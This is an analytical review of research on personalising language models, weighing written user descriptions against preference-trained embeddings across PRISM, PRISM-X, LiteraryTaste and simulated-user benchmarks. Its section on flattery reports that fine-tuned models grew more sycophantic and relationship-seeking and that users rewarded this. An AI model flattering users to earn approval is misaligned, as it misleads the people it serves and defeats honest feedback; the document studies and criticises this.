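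A specific request such as "keep it shorter" therefore seems more useful to a model than a general priority such as "be concise and helpful". But participants wrote these comments after reading several answers, when they had something to object to. PRISM doesn't show whether they could have made the same requests beforehand, as custom instructions require.

The reasons people gave for their choices were a poorer guide to length. They were associated with the qualities people said they had perceived in the winning answer (standardised association 0.55), but barely with the text measures (0.03) or length (0.05). People who chose a longer answer typically said it was informative. This need not be the kind of false explanation that Nisbett and Wilson described, because the answer's length may be part of why it seemed informative. Participants also reported the qualities and the reasons at the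 same time and in nearly the same words, so the two would agree in any case.

### Why six conversations are too few

If people cannot state how much weight they give to length, a system might estimate it from their ratings. That requires people to differ in a lasting way, and Chen found that they do. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 9 per cent of people have a negative weight and prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. Fradkin and colleagues got the same estimate from Arena votes.

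Identifying those people is much harder. Chen split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's weights from each half. The average correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.021, which is practically zero, so the estimates were not reliable.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose half of a large group of people have coins that land heads 55 per cent of the time, and the other half have coins that do so 45 per cent of the time. If thousands of people each toss their coin six times, the results are enough to show that the coins differ, because extreme results turn up slightly more often than they would if every coin were fair, but one person's six tosses reveal very little about which coin that person has.

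The same reasoning applies to the weights. The correlation between two halves should be

σ² / (σ² + ν²)

where σ is the real spread between people and ν is the random error in an estimate from one half. Chen simulated the study with a true spread of 0.17 for length and got a correlation of 0.044. By this formula, the error in each half was then about 0.8, nearly five times as large as the differences it was supposed to reveal. Much of the error is real variation from one conversation to the next. People gave length more weight, for example, when they had written a long message or chosen a controversial topic.

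More conversations would reduce the error, but slowly. According to a standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, it would take about 65 conversations of this kind before half of the variation in people's estimated weights reflected real differences. Choosing the pairs of answers carefully, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, could reduce that number, since PRISM's participants rated whatever the models wrote.

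The evidence that the differences are lasting also depends on the statistical model. When Chen estimated the spread with a method that makes fewer assumptions, the uncertainty range for length was wide enough to include zero.

Even a poor estimate could be useful if it helped predict which answers a person would prefer. For people with at least four conversations, Chen predicted which of two answers they would rate higher in a conversation left out of the training data. A pooled model that used only the features of the answers, with no personal information, was right 65.8 per cent of the time. Chen then added one source of information at a time.

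| Added to the pooled model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Stated priorities, applied to the text measures | −0.23 |
| The person's own weights, from their other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, applied to others' opinions of the models | +0.02 |
| What the person wrote about how AI should behave | +0.06 |
| Comments on the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
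| The person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Nothing personal, but a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one more correct prediction in 800. Improving the pooled model, which still used no personal information, gave nine more correct predictions in 800. Extra information can make predictions worse because the model can learn accidental patterns from it.

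This is close to a direct comparison of asking people and observing them, and neither did well. Observation was clearly better in only one of six comparisons, mainly because the stated priorities had made that prediction worse. Individual ratings were somewhat more useful for predicting scores than for predicting their order, but a system choosing between two answers needs the order. This is consistent with the PRISM-X experiment, in which training on an individual's ratings added little to pooled training.

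The results apply to about six conversations per person, with answers of around 50 words from 2023 models. They don't rule out larger gains for somebody who has used the same assistant every day for a year.

### Statements that hold up after two years

Written statements, unlike estimated weights, are very stable over time. Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92.0 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent in the meantime.

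Agreement was a loose standard, however, since 46.8 per cent edited their statement when given the chance. The average edit inserted, deleted or replaced 121 characters. That is around twenty words in a text of two to five sentences, though Kirk and colleagues call it small. The only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2 to 49.8 per cent of participants.

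A stated preference can also be stable without being accurate. Somebody who always says they like concise answers but always rates longer ones higher is consistent, but their statement is misleading. In PRISM, the reasons people gave were fairly consistent from one half of a person's conversations to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76, but had little connection with the measurable features of the answers people chose.

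Broad statements are also easy to keep endorsing. Many participants had asked for factual and professional answers, and few people would reject that two years later. Participants saw their old statements before judging them, and people can be quick to accept what an experimenter presents as their own view, as Johansson and colleagues showed by swapping photographs. A harder test would be to have people write a new statement without seeing the old one, then check which better predicts their current ratings.

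The 92 per cent figure shows that a product needn't discard a general description just because it is old, but more specific preferences may not last as long. In HorizonBench's survey, for instance, some everyday preferences changed within weeks of an experience such as a trip.

### A hundred choices from each reader

Six conversations may be too few. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected many more judgements from each person, paying 60 readers to choose between the two literary passages in each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old and modern novels, poems, online stories and language models.

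Before seeing any passages, the readers answered a survey that asked which genres they enjoyed, why they read, and how important they found 12 qualities, such as an original style, rich characters or a surprising plot. Three readers judged each pair of passages, and their agreement was only slightly above chance, averaging 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. There is therefore far more room to personalise for taste in fiction than for a preference people share, such as the one for fuller answers.

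For each reader, Chung and colleagues trained a separate model on 90 choices and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until every choice had been tested. The best method, which adjusted all the weights of a small language model, correctly predicted 75.8 per cent of the choices. When trained to predict which passage the majority of three readers preferred, the same method was right 67.7 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well at predicting the majority without seeing any of the readers' choices.

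The researchers tried several ways of adding the survey answers:

| Method | Choices predicted correctly, per cent |
|---|---|
| One model trained on everybody's choices, with each reader's survey answers added to the passages | 54.4 |
| o4-mini with five of the reader's choices | 56.5 |
| o4-mini with five choices and the survey answers | 59.2 |
| o4-mini with the survey answers alone | 61.4 |
| o4-mini with a profile that a model wrote from 90 choices | 61.4 |
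| A simple model whose weights depend on the survey answers | 62.4 |
| A separate model trained on 90 of the reader's choices | 75.8 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use for predicting choices. Every result with the survey does look poor compared with 75.8 per cent.

But 75.8 per cent is probably too high. The researchers saved each reader's model after each of ten passes through the training data and reported whichever version did best on a test of only ten pairs. The best of ten models guessing at random on ten pairs would get about 74 per cent right on average. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so the real inflation must be smaller than that, but it could still be large. The majority model's tests had about 200 pairs each, and on a test that size the best of ten random guessers would average only about 55 per cent. The comparison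 between 75.8 and 67.7 therefore favours the personal models.

Logistic regression, a simpler method that didn't involve picking the best version, correctly predicted about 62 per cent of a reader's choices from their other 90, barely more than the 61.4 per cent o4-mini achieved with the survey alone. On these figures, a short survey was about as useful for prediction as 90 choices. The claim that choices are much more informative depends on the method whose score is hardest to trust.

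Neither figure measures purely personal taste. A model can get many choices right by predicting what readers in general like, which o4-mini evidently does fairly well. The survey was also crude. A reader who values a surprising plot has little chance to find one in 150 words, and ticking "romance" doesn't show what prose style a reader prefers. Nobody asked the readers to describe their own taste, so the experiment tests a questionnaire, not a user description.

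### How much of a taste fits into words

A person may struggle to describe a taste because they lack insight into it, or because the taste itself is hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the second difficulty. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with records of how people received them, such as upvotes for jokes, prizes for papers and decisions to publish a story.

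The study was designed to compare three models on each of 42 prediction tasks. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. The second also used criteria written in words, which a language model applied to each text. One criterion for short stories was "deliberate contrasts of image and tone". The third learned directly from the texts and their reception, and could also use the other models' scores. If the third model predicts better than the second, it has picked up something the written criteria left out.

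The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is guessing. The share of the predictable taste that the criteria capture is then

(accuracy with written criteria − 0.5) / (accuracy of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the two accuracies were 0.665 and 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives a ratio of 0.165 / 0.292, or 57 per cent. For upvotes on jokes, the accuracies were 0.721 and 0.760, and the same calculation gives 85 per cent.

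In an analysis of 19 tasks, the average share that written criteria failed to capture varied greatly between fields:

| Field | Share not captured by written criteria, per cent |
|---|---|
| Press releases | 11 |
| Mathematics | 12 |
| Public comments on US regulations | 14 |
| Software | 14 |
| Humour | 15 |
| Creative writing | 39 |
| Peer review | 39 |

Spangher and colleagues call humour highly articulable because about 85 per cent of the taste in it can be put into words. Their introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review as fields where only 61 to 85 per cent can be, but humour is at the top of that range and the other two are near the bottom. Humour stands out because a program can check so little of it, about 30 per cent. A language model can judge whether a joke misdirects the listener before the reveal, but nobody has written a simple program that can.

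Neither more criteria, better wording nor stronger judges closed the gap. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. Two people who read examples that only the full model had rated highly often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but struggled to describe them precisely enough for another model to recognise.

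The gap also affects which texts a system would select. When the two models picked different stories as the best response to the same writing prompt, the readers' favourite was the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as it was the other model's. A system that optimised stories for written criteria alone would move away from what readers like.

These results show what is lost when knowledge of a taste is put into words, even with an enormous amount of evidence about that taste. They count against storing fine literary preferences as a written summary, but only fairly weakly against doing so for jokes or software. They don't measure how well users describe themselves, because the criteria came from automated searches that looked for patterns in thousands of judged texts and drew on published guidelines. An ordinary user has neither resource, and may be unable to state a criterion that such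 a search finds easily. But people can sometimes do better than the search. When the researchers asked annotators why editors had placed stories where they did on news homepages, familiar news values such as timeliness and conflict explained roughly 69 to 90 per cent of the placements, although the written criteria had predicted them poorly.

Spangher and colleagues also study the taste that people share. They treat personal preference as part of the noise that their models cannot predict, because most of their records combine many people's reactions or contain one decision with no record of who made it. If Nadia alone dislikes twists, their method counts her vote against a popular story as an error. These data cannot show how much of such a personal dislike could be put into words, either by Nadia or by a model that had seen her choices.

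## A blind experiment comparing prompting and fine-tuning with real users

Chen used PRISM's ratings to predict which of two existing answers a person would prefer. A personalised chatbot must write new answers that the person will like, which is harder. Kirk and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in PRISM-X. In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, returned to compare models without knowing which was which. The researchers had built the models from what these people had written and rated two years earlier.

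### Four models side by side

| Model | What it learned from PRISM's ratings | What it read about the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Nothing | Nothing |
| Prompted | Nothing | A written description |
| Pooled | What participants in general preferred | Nothing |
| Personalised | What participants in general preferred, and how each one differed | That participant's user embedding |

Both fine-tuned models started from the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Kirk and colleagues trained the pooled model with ordinary DPO and the personalised one with P-DPO, using the version that builds each user embedding from ten clusters. The other settings were the same, so comparing the two models shows the benefit of including information about who gave each rating.

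The prompted model was a Llama model with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its prompt included either a short or a long description of the participant. The short description contained only demographic facts such as age, education and employment. The long one added the participant's own statement from 2023 and GPT-4o's profile of their past conversations and ratings. All the models were instructed to write around 50 words.

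Participants held four rounds of conversation, one each about anything they liked, their emotional wellbeing, their values and something controversial. In each round, they wrote an opening message and read the four models' answers side by side. They picked the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. They then had two minutes to chat with all four models before ranking them, rating each from 0 to 100 and saying what they would pay for it.

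### Which answers people preferred

The fine-tuned models did best on every measure of preference, and the prompted model did worse than the generic one.

| | Personalised | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first answers picked as best, per cent | 31.8 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 17.7 |
| Odds of ranking first after the chat, relative to generic | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating relative to generic, in points | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
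| Weekly payment relative to generic, in dollars | +0.43 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.22 |

Odds of 1.70 mean that participants were 1.7 times as likely to rank that model first as the generic one. In direct comparisons, participants ranked the personalised model above the generic model 59 per cent of the time and above the prompted model 65 per cent. These are clear advantages, but many participants still preferred the other model in a given round.

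To find out what people would pay, the researchers told them that a random draw would select one of the models, and that anyone who bid at least the cost price would get a weekly subscription at that price. Under this rule people do best by bidding what the model is worth to them, because the bid doesn't affect the price. The average bid was $2.96, and the personalised model's premium over the generic one was about a seventh of that. Participants learned afterwards that no subscriptions were for sale.

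The fine-tuned models' advantage didn't differ reliably between the four kinds of conversation, although PRISM had no separate category for emotional wellbeing. The advantage was still present two years after participants gave their ratings.

Participants were poor at telling whether a model had information about them. In 79.4 per cent of rounds, the first answer they liked most was also the one that felt most personalised. The pooled model had no information about them but felt more personalised than the generic one, while the prompted model, which had at least their age and employment in its prompt, felt the least personalised. Asking users whether a product's answers feel personal may therefore only measure whether they like the answers.

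Participants' behaviour only weakly indicated which model they preferred. The model they rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72 per cent of cases. But the model they wrote to first, or typed most to, matched their stated favourite in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. A system that learned from how much people typed would often promote a model they didn't prefer.

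### How much length explains

The first answers averaged 355 characters from the fine-tuned models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one, or roughly 59, 51 and 44 words at six characters a word. The fine-tuned models therefore tended to exceed the word limit that applied to all the models, while the prompted model stayed below it. This difference in length matters because these participants tended to prefer longer answers.

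Kirk and colleagues estimated how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. The arrows show the effect of this adjustment, and all numbers are relative to the generic model.

| | Personalised | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being picked as best first answer | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking first after the chat | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
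| Rating, in points | +5.78 → +3.26 | +4.33 → +2.54 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

The prompted model's disadvantage disappears in first choices and rankings and shrinks by about half in ratings. The personalised model keeps some advantage on all three measures, though barely in first choices, where the uncertainty range starts at 1.00.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that this remaining advantage comes from personalisation to the individual. The first choices give some support for that, since the pooled model's advantage there almost vanishes. In the rankings, however, the pooled model has exactly the same remaining advantage as the personalised one, so something other than length put both ahead of the generic model, and it didn't require knowing who the participant was.

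Adjusting for length can remove part of a real benefit, because people may prefer slightly fuller answers, and longer answers can contain more useful detail. But this preference is easy to put into words, and a system prompt could have specified 60 words instead of 50. The experiment didn't include a generic model with that instruction, so it can't show how much of the benefit of fine-tuning one sentence could have provided.

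### The larger prompted model did worse

Participants rated the 70-billion-parameter prompted model 6.0 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one and were less likely to pick its first answers. It also placed lower in the final rankings, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The average penalty of 3.61 points for prompting came mostly from the larger model. Based on a rough calculation combining estimates in the paper's appendix, the smaller prompted model was within two points of the generic model, while the larger one was about seven points below it.

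That is surprising, since larger models usually write better answers. One possible explanation is that the larger model kept to the word limit more strictly. Only the prompted model came in the larger size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a description from a dislike of the larger model's answers. The result for the smaller model is probably a better guide to the effect of these descriptions, and it suggests they made little difference.

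### What individual ratings added

The pooled model's ratings were 4.33 points higher than the generic model's, three-quarters of the personalised model's 5.78-point gain. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises PRISM-X as finding that users preferred models fine-tuned on user preferences to generic and prompted ones. That is accurate, but readers could easily take it as support for training on each individual's feedback, for which the evidence is much weaker.

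The difference between the personalised and pooled models was 1.46 points out of 100, while one person's ratings typically varied by about 22 points between conversations for reasons the statistical model didn't account for. The personalised model led in first choices and was ahead by ten cents a week in payment, but both leads narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. The two models were practically equal in rankings, with the personalised one ahead in 51 per cent of direct comparisons.

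Even the 1.46 points depend on how the analysis handles technical failures. In 6.7 per cent of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of an answer, most often from the pooled model. When this happened on the first turn, they rated the model about 56 points lower. The main analysis adjusts for these errors. Kirk and colleagues also repeated it in other ways, and subtracting their estimates gives the advantage of the personalised model in each case:

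| Treatment of errors | Advantage over the pooled model, in points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.0 |
| Statistical adjustment (the main analysis) | 1.5 |
| Leave out each conversation with an error | 0.9 |
| Leave out each round in which any model had an error | 0.7 |
| Leave out each participant who saw an error | 0.4 |

The main estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so advantages as small as those in the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The statistical adjustment keeps more of the data, and it fitted better than the other methods that kept all of it. The personalised model was ahead with every method, but its true advantage may be less than one point.

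Kirk and colleagues had considered the opposite risk, that training on people who want contradictory things would produce a model that suits nobody, but they found no sign of this. Majority voting does little harm when most people agree, and they seem to agree about length, since Chen estimates that only about 9 per cent prefer shorter answers. PRISM also has too few conversations per person to measure most individual tastes, and answers of around 50 words leave little room for differences in structure or detail. A larger individual benefit might therefore appear with longer answers and more ratings from each person.

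The experiment could also have given participants a model with somebody else's embedding. If they had liked it as much as their own, the personalised model's small advantage would have to come from some effect of P-DPO other than personalisation. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues ran this kind of check on steering vectors, but only with simulated users.

### Descriptions that participants didn't write for the purpose

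One participant in the paper's appendix is a retired man aged between 55 and 64. The text listed as his preference description is about how people should work together to reach their goals, and includes the words "People are stronger when in unity". It contains nothing about how answers should read, so it can't help a model choose between a short answer and a long one. It looks more like a reply to PRISM's question about participants' own values.

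GPT-4o's profile of the same man fills that gap using his past choices. It describes him as someone who favours "informative and concise" answers and tends to reject wordy or opinionated ones. The prompt in PRISM-X could therefore include preferences that a participant had shown but never stated.

If poor self-description had been the main problem, the long description should have done better than demographic facts alone, but ratings were only 0.9 points lower with demographic facts (uncertainty range from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher). Kirk and colleagues also give average ratings of 59 for the long description and 52 for the short one. Those figures are close to the estimates for the best and worst of the four prompted versions, which also differ in model size, so the gap may partly reflect model size.

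The long description may have failed because the profiles contained little specific to each person. GPT-4o's instructions included a sample profile of an older man who values collaboration and prefers clear, factual and neutral answers. The retired man's profile is very similar. The sample may have come from his data, but it was also in the instructions for everyone else's profile, which could have made the profiles more alike.

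The small Llama models may also have been poor at acting on descriptions. The personalised model was trained to use its embeddings, whereas the prompted model was not trained to use written descriptions. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a second model on the same ratings, with a written description in place of each embedding. Balepur and colleagues trained a model in roughly this way, using descriptions that another model had inferred.

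In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, two kinds of description, read by models without special training, did worse than embeddings that a model had learned to use. They suggest that the embeddings capture preferences that "cannot be articulated in natural language", but the result doesn't establish this. Nobody asked the participants to write instructions for these models, see the results and revise the wording, as a user of custom instructions can.

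The researchers caution against drawing general conclusions about prompting, because they used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with frontier models. They also argue that embeddings are efficient. An embedding took up the space of 10 tokens, compared with an average of 175 for the short description and 581 for the long one, and a model has to process these tokens whenever it answers. The saving matters for a company with many users, although 581 tokens is tiny compared with the long chat histories that models now read.

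### Fine-tuning also increased flattery

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete details suited to the user's situation. The first column compares the two fine-tuned models with the other two. The second shows how much higher participants rated a conversation that scored one point higher on the trait, with length and the other traits held equal.

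| Trait | Increase with fine-tuning | Rating points for each point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' ratings. Specificity contributed about 2.2 points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. These are associations, so they don't prove that the traits caused the higher ratings. But they suggest that the fine-tuned models did well mostly by being more useful, and partly by being more flattering and friendly.

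Participants' comparative feedback conflicted with their stated preferences. Kirk and colleagues found 20 common themes in the participants' written statements, including honesty, impartiality and presenting several viewpoints, but not agreement or flattery. A system that learned only from ratings would move away from what these people had asked for.

In conversations with the fine-tuned models, when participants were more agreeable and full of praise, the model's next answer also tended to be slightly more sycophantic. Sycophantic answers had a similar but weaker effect on what participants wrote next. The conversations lasted only two minutes, so PRISM-X doesn't show whether this harms anybody. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice weakened people's intentions to behave considerately in conflicts with others.

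Prompting doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy. The prompted model had the lowest sycophancy score in PRISM-X, but also the lowest specificity score. Wang, Wu and colleagues found in their tests that adding a profile made frontier models far more likely to side with the user. Written instructions do have the advantage that users can ask the model to disagree when it has reason to. Users who train a model through ratings may reward flattery without realising it.

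### Experiments with newer models

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers from Cambridge, Stanford and other universities, tested prompting with much stronger models on people's real requests. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent requests, then added events from the past month. For each request, a retrieval system selected nine pieces of this personal information. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered once with those nine pieces and once without them, and the participant said which answer they would rather receive. After quality checks, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people.

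They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the information. The rows for individual models report results with the ordinary instruction, which was to use it where relevant and appropriate.

| | Preferred the answer with personal information, per cent | About the same, per cent | Preferred the answer without it, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious instruction | 43.3 | 16.1 | 40.6 |
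| Ordinary instruction | 38.7 | 19.4 | 41.9 |
| Strong instruction | 34.6 | 16.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7 | 9.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 15.4 | 36.5 |

Personal information gave no consistent advantage, and people liked the answers less when the prompt pushed the model to use more of it. The weakness of the Llama models therefore cannot be the only reason that prompting did badly in PRISM-X. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 did better with the information, but Gemini did much worse. If the judgements were spread evenly, each of these three results is based on only about 90 of them, which is enough to be fairly confident that Gemini did worse but not that the other two did better.

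The judgements were also unreliable. When ten participants compared the same answers again three days later, they made the same choice only 68 per cent of the time. The researchers had selected the requests for which personal information changed the answer most, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Much of the information was about people's lives rather than their tastes in answers. Knowing what somebody did last month may help with planning a trip, but it is little help in judging whether they like answers that contain tables.

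Longer use can also change how people see a model, whether or not it is personalised. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of an earlier survey, another's had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third's had no personal information. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how participants shared information and sought advice, effects that a two-minute comparison could easily miss.

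Neither of these experiments included a fine-tuned model. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues that personalised models through both prompts and training, but it measured political persuasion rather than which answers people liked. Personalisation had a small effect on persuasion compared with other factors, such as the model's size. We don't yet know how a frontier model given a carefully written description of a person compares with one trained on that person's ratings.

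## Comparisons using simulated users and recorded texts

Participants in PRISM-X saw little difference between a model trained on their own ratings and one trained on everyone's. Earlier tests had suggested a much larger benefit, but few of them involved people choosing the answers they liked. In some, a language model plays the user and chooses an answer, and in others a program compares the model's output with something a person once wrote or decided. Researchers can repeat such tests hundreds of times while developing a method, and the case for personalised fine-tuning depends largely on these tests.

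### The tests behind P-RLHF

Li and colleagues tested P-RLHF, which learns a user embedding from each person's ratings, in three experiments of increasing realism. In the first, which used Reddit posts, seven simulated workers always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter. On 50 new posts, the personalised model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although no summary in the training data was empty. For an unknown user, its summaries were about as long as those of a model trained on all the workers' choices together. The method can therefore learn opposite behaviour for different users, at least when each user has one perfectly consistent preference and has made many choices.

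The second experiment used six artificial profiles from a dataset by Jang and colleagues, in three opposing pairs concerning expertise, informativeness and style. In the informativeness pair, one profile specifies concise answers and the other informative ones. GPT-4 chose between answers based on a sentence stating each profile's preference. Li and colleagues treated each profile as a user and trained their model on these choices without showing it the sentences. GPT-4 then used the same sentences to compare the model's answers to 50 new requests with those of three opponents, all built on Tulu, a 7-billion-parameter model.

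| Opponent | Average win rate of the personalised model, per cent | Range across the six profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu without personal information | 88.9 | 60 to 100 |
| Tulu with pooled training on the same choices | 90.9 | 63 to 100 |
| Tulu with the user's true preference in its prompt | 70.2 | 48 to 90 |

Pooled training didn't help the second comparison model, as expected when users want opposite things. The lowest figure in every row is for the simulated user who wanted informative answers. An ordinary model already tends to give fairly full answers, so this user had little to gain.

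Li and colleagues expected the third opponent to set the standard for their personalised model, since the opponent's prompt contained the exact preference that GPT-4 used to judge the answers, but the personalised model beat it. This result has no bearing on whether people can articulate their preferences, because the prompt already stated the preference perfectly. The opponent, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, didn't follow that statement as well as the personalised model, which was trained on many examples of the desired behaviour. Better training in following descriptions, of the kind Lee and colleagues gave Janus, is another possible remedy.

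In the third experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on PRISM's real ratings in several ways, always with each participant's demographic facts and stated preferences in the prompt. The pooled model could distinguish participants only by this text, while the personalised versions also learned embeddings. GPT-4o, playing the participant, preferred the personalised versions' answers to the pooled model's in 62 to 66 per cent of cases.

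Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so a win rate above 50 per cent does not by itself show that a model was better. Two equally good models that tied on 30 per cent of the samples and split the rest evenly would each have a win rate of 65 per cent. The test had only 76 samples from 20 users, and the difference between the best version and the worst amounts to three samples. Ten of those users had contributed nothing to training. For them, the personalised model had only the generic embedding and the same kind of description that the competing model was given, so any advantage must have come from something other than their own feedback.

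Another version used embeddings but no text about the user. It comes close to the comparison missing from PRISM-X, which would test a learned embedding against a written description after both models had trained on the same ratings. Its win rate against the pooled model was 51.3 per cent on the original 20 users and 65.4 per cent on 70 users with 256 samples. The larger test deserves more weight, but its win rate still includes ties. The judge was also GPT-4o rather than the participant, and it worked from the participant's demographic facts, written statements, comments and other ratings.

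### Reward factorisation with simulated and real users

Shenfeld and colleagues represent a user as a few weights on shared reward functions, and they too began with artificial preferences. They defined seven attributes, such as length and formality, each with two opposite traits, and gave each simulated user one trait from each of two attributes. This made 84 users, from 21 possible pairs of attributes and four combinations of traits per pair. GPT-4o wrote answers with contrasting traits and then chose between them in each user's role.

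The researchers based their second set of simulated users on PRISM profiles. They kept only prompts likely to cause disagreement and had a model revise existing answers to suit particular users. In both sets, reward factorisation beat pooled training after a handful of choices from a new user. Win rates improved by around 10 per cent for the PRISM users and more than 25 per cent for users with two assigned traits. Training a separate reward model for each user did badly, and needed more than 500 choices from one person to reach full performance.

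Shenfeld and colleagues also compared their method, reward factorisation, with instructions written by PRISM's participants. A model with a participant's instructions in its prompt beat an unpersonalised model 61.9 per cent of the time. Reward factorisation did so 76.7 per cent of the time after five choices and 80.2 per cent after ten. This appears to be direct evidence that choices convey more than self-descriptions, since real people wrote the descriptions.

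However, reward factorisation learned from choices made by a language model playing each user, and a language model also judged the results. Each simulated user's profile included the instructions given to the prompted model, along with demographic facts, values and ratings of importance. Because the choices were based on the whole profile, reward factorisation had indirect access to more information than the prompt contained. The gap between 62 and 80 per cent may reflect this advantage as much as any weakness in what the participants wrote.

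The human trial is more informative. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific or technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 choices that set their weights and then 15 that tested the result, without knowing when the first stage ended. They preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary answer 67 per cent of the time (uncertainty range 57 to 77 per cent). Some chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others had little preference.

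The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so this trial didn't change any language model's weights. Instead, they asked GPT-4o to revise its ordinary answer according to a short instruction naming two traits, repeated this with random traits, and used the volunteer's preference weights to select the best revision. The system learned preferences from choices but used written prompts to produce the answers. The trial supports learning from people's choices, and it also suggests that a strong model can apply preferences stated in a few words.

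The study did not show volunteers any revisions selected with another person's weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the 67 per cent was due to personalisation. Volunteers might have preferred the revised answers regardless of whose weights selected them, or most of them might have shared a taste for, say, confident answers.

### Users built from reward models

Simulated users made from short descriptions tend to resemble one another. To get a more varied population, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, built simulated users from ten existing reward models, which give answers numerical scores and differ in what they score highly. A simulated user's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the ten scores, as in reward factorisation.

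Suppose only two reward models matter. The first gives one recipe 2 points and another 1, while the second gives them 0 and 4. A user who puts 90 per cent of the weight on the first model scores the recipes 1.8 and 1.3 and picks the first. A user with equal weights scores them 1 and 2.5 and picks the second. A researcher can create as many different users as needed by choosing the weights at random.

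Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 open-ended requests and eight answers to each from strong models of the time, so that choices would depend on taste more than on obvious differences in quality. They compared 1,000 of their own users with 500 written personas, which they gave to a single reward model. One answer won a majority of votes on close to 90 per cent of the requests with the personas, but on only about half with their own users.

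To check whether the simulated users were realistic as well as varied, the researchers had them answer opinion-poll questions. The distribution of their answers scored 0.839 for similarity to that of the US population, where 1 is a perfect match. This was higher than the score of any language model in an earlier study. But a simulated population can match the overall distribution even if none of its members behaves like a real person, and the researchers don't claim that their users faithfully reproduce human behaviour. They compare the benchmark to ImageNet, an image collection on which progress proved useful even though sorting photographs into 120 dog breeds isn't a realistic task.

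One of their experiments shows that a test of personalisation can easily measure something else. They put examples from a user's history in the prompt of Llama 3 8B and scored its new answers with that user's weights. The answers the user had liked most worked best as examples, but the user's least favourite answers, falsely labelled as favourites, still gave better results than no examples. All the examples came from stronger models than Llama, so it could improve by imitating them, whatever the user's taste. A researcher who compared these results only with those of a model given no examples would have attributed the improvement to personalisation.

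These users' tastes were never written in words, which avoids one weakness of personas. However, the users are designed so that each one's reward is a weighted sum, which is a weakness when testing methods such as reward factorisation, which assumes exactly this.

### Retrieval and adapters on recorded texts

Tests with recorded texts use real people's data and need no simulated judge. In LaMP, the most common benchmark of this kind, a model receives part of a person's history and must reproduce something else that the person wrote or decided. The tasks include predicting the star rating of a product review and writing the subject line of an email. The score depends on how closely the output matches the record.

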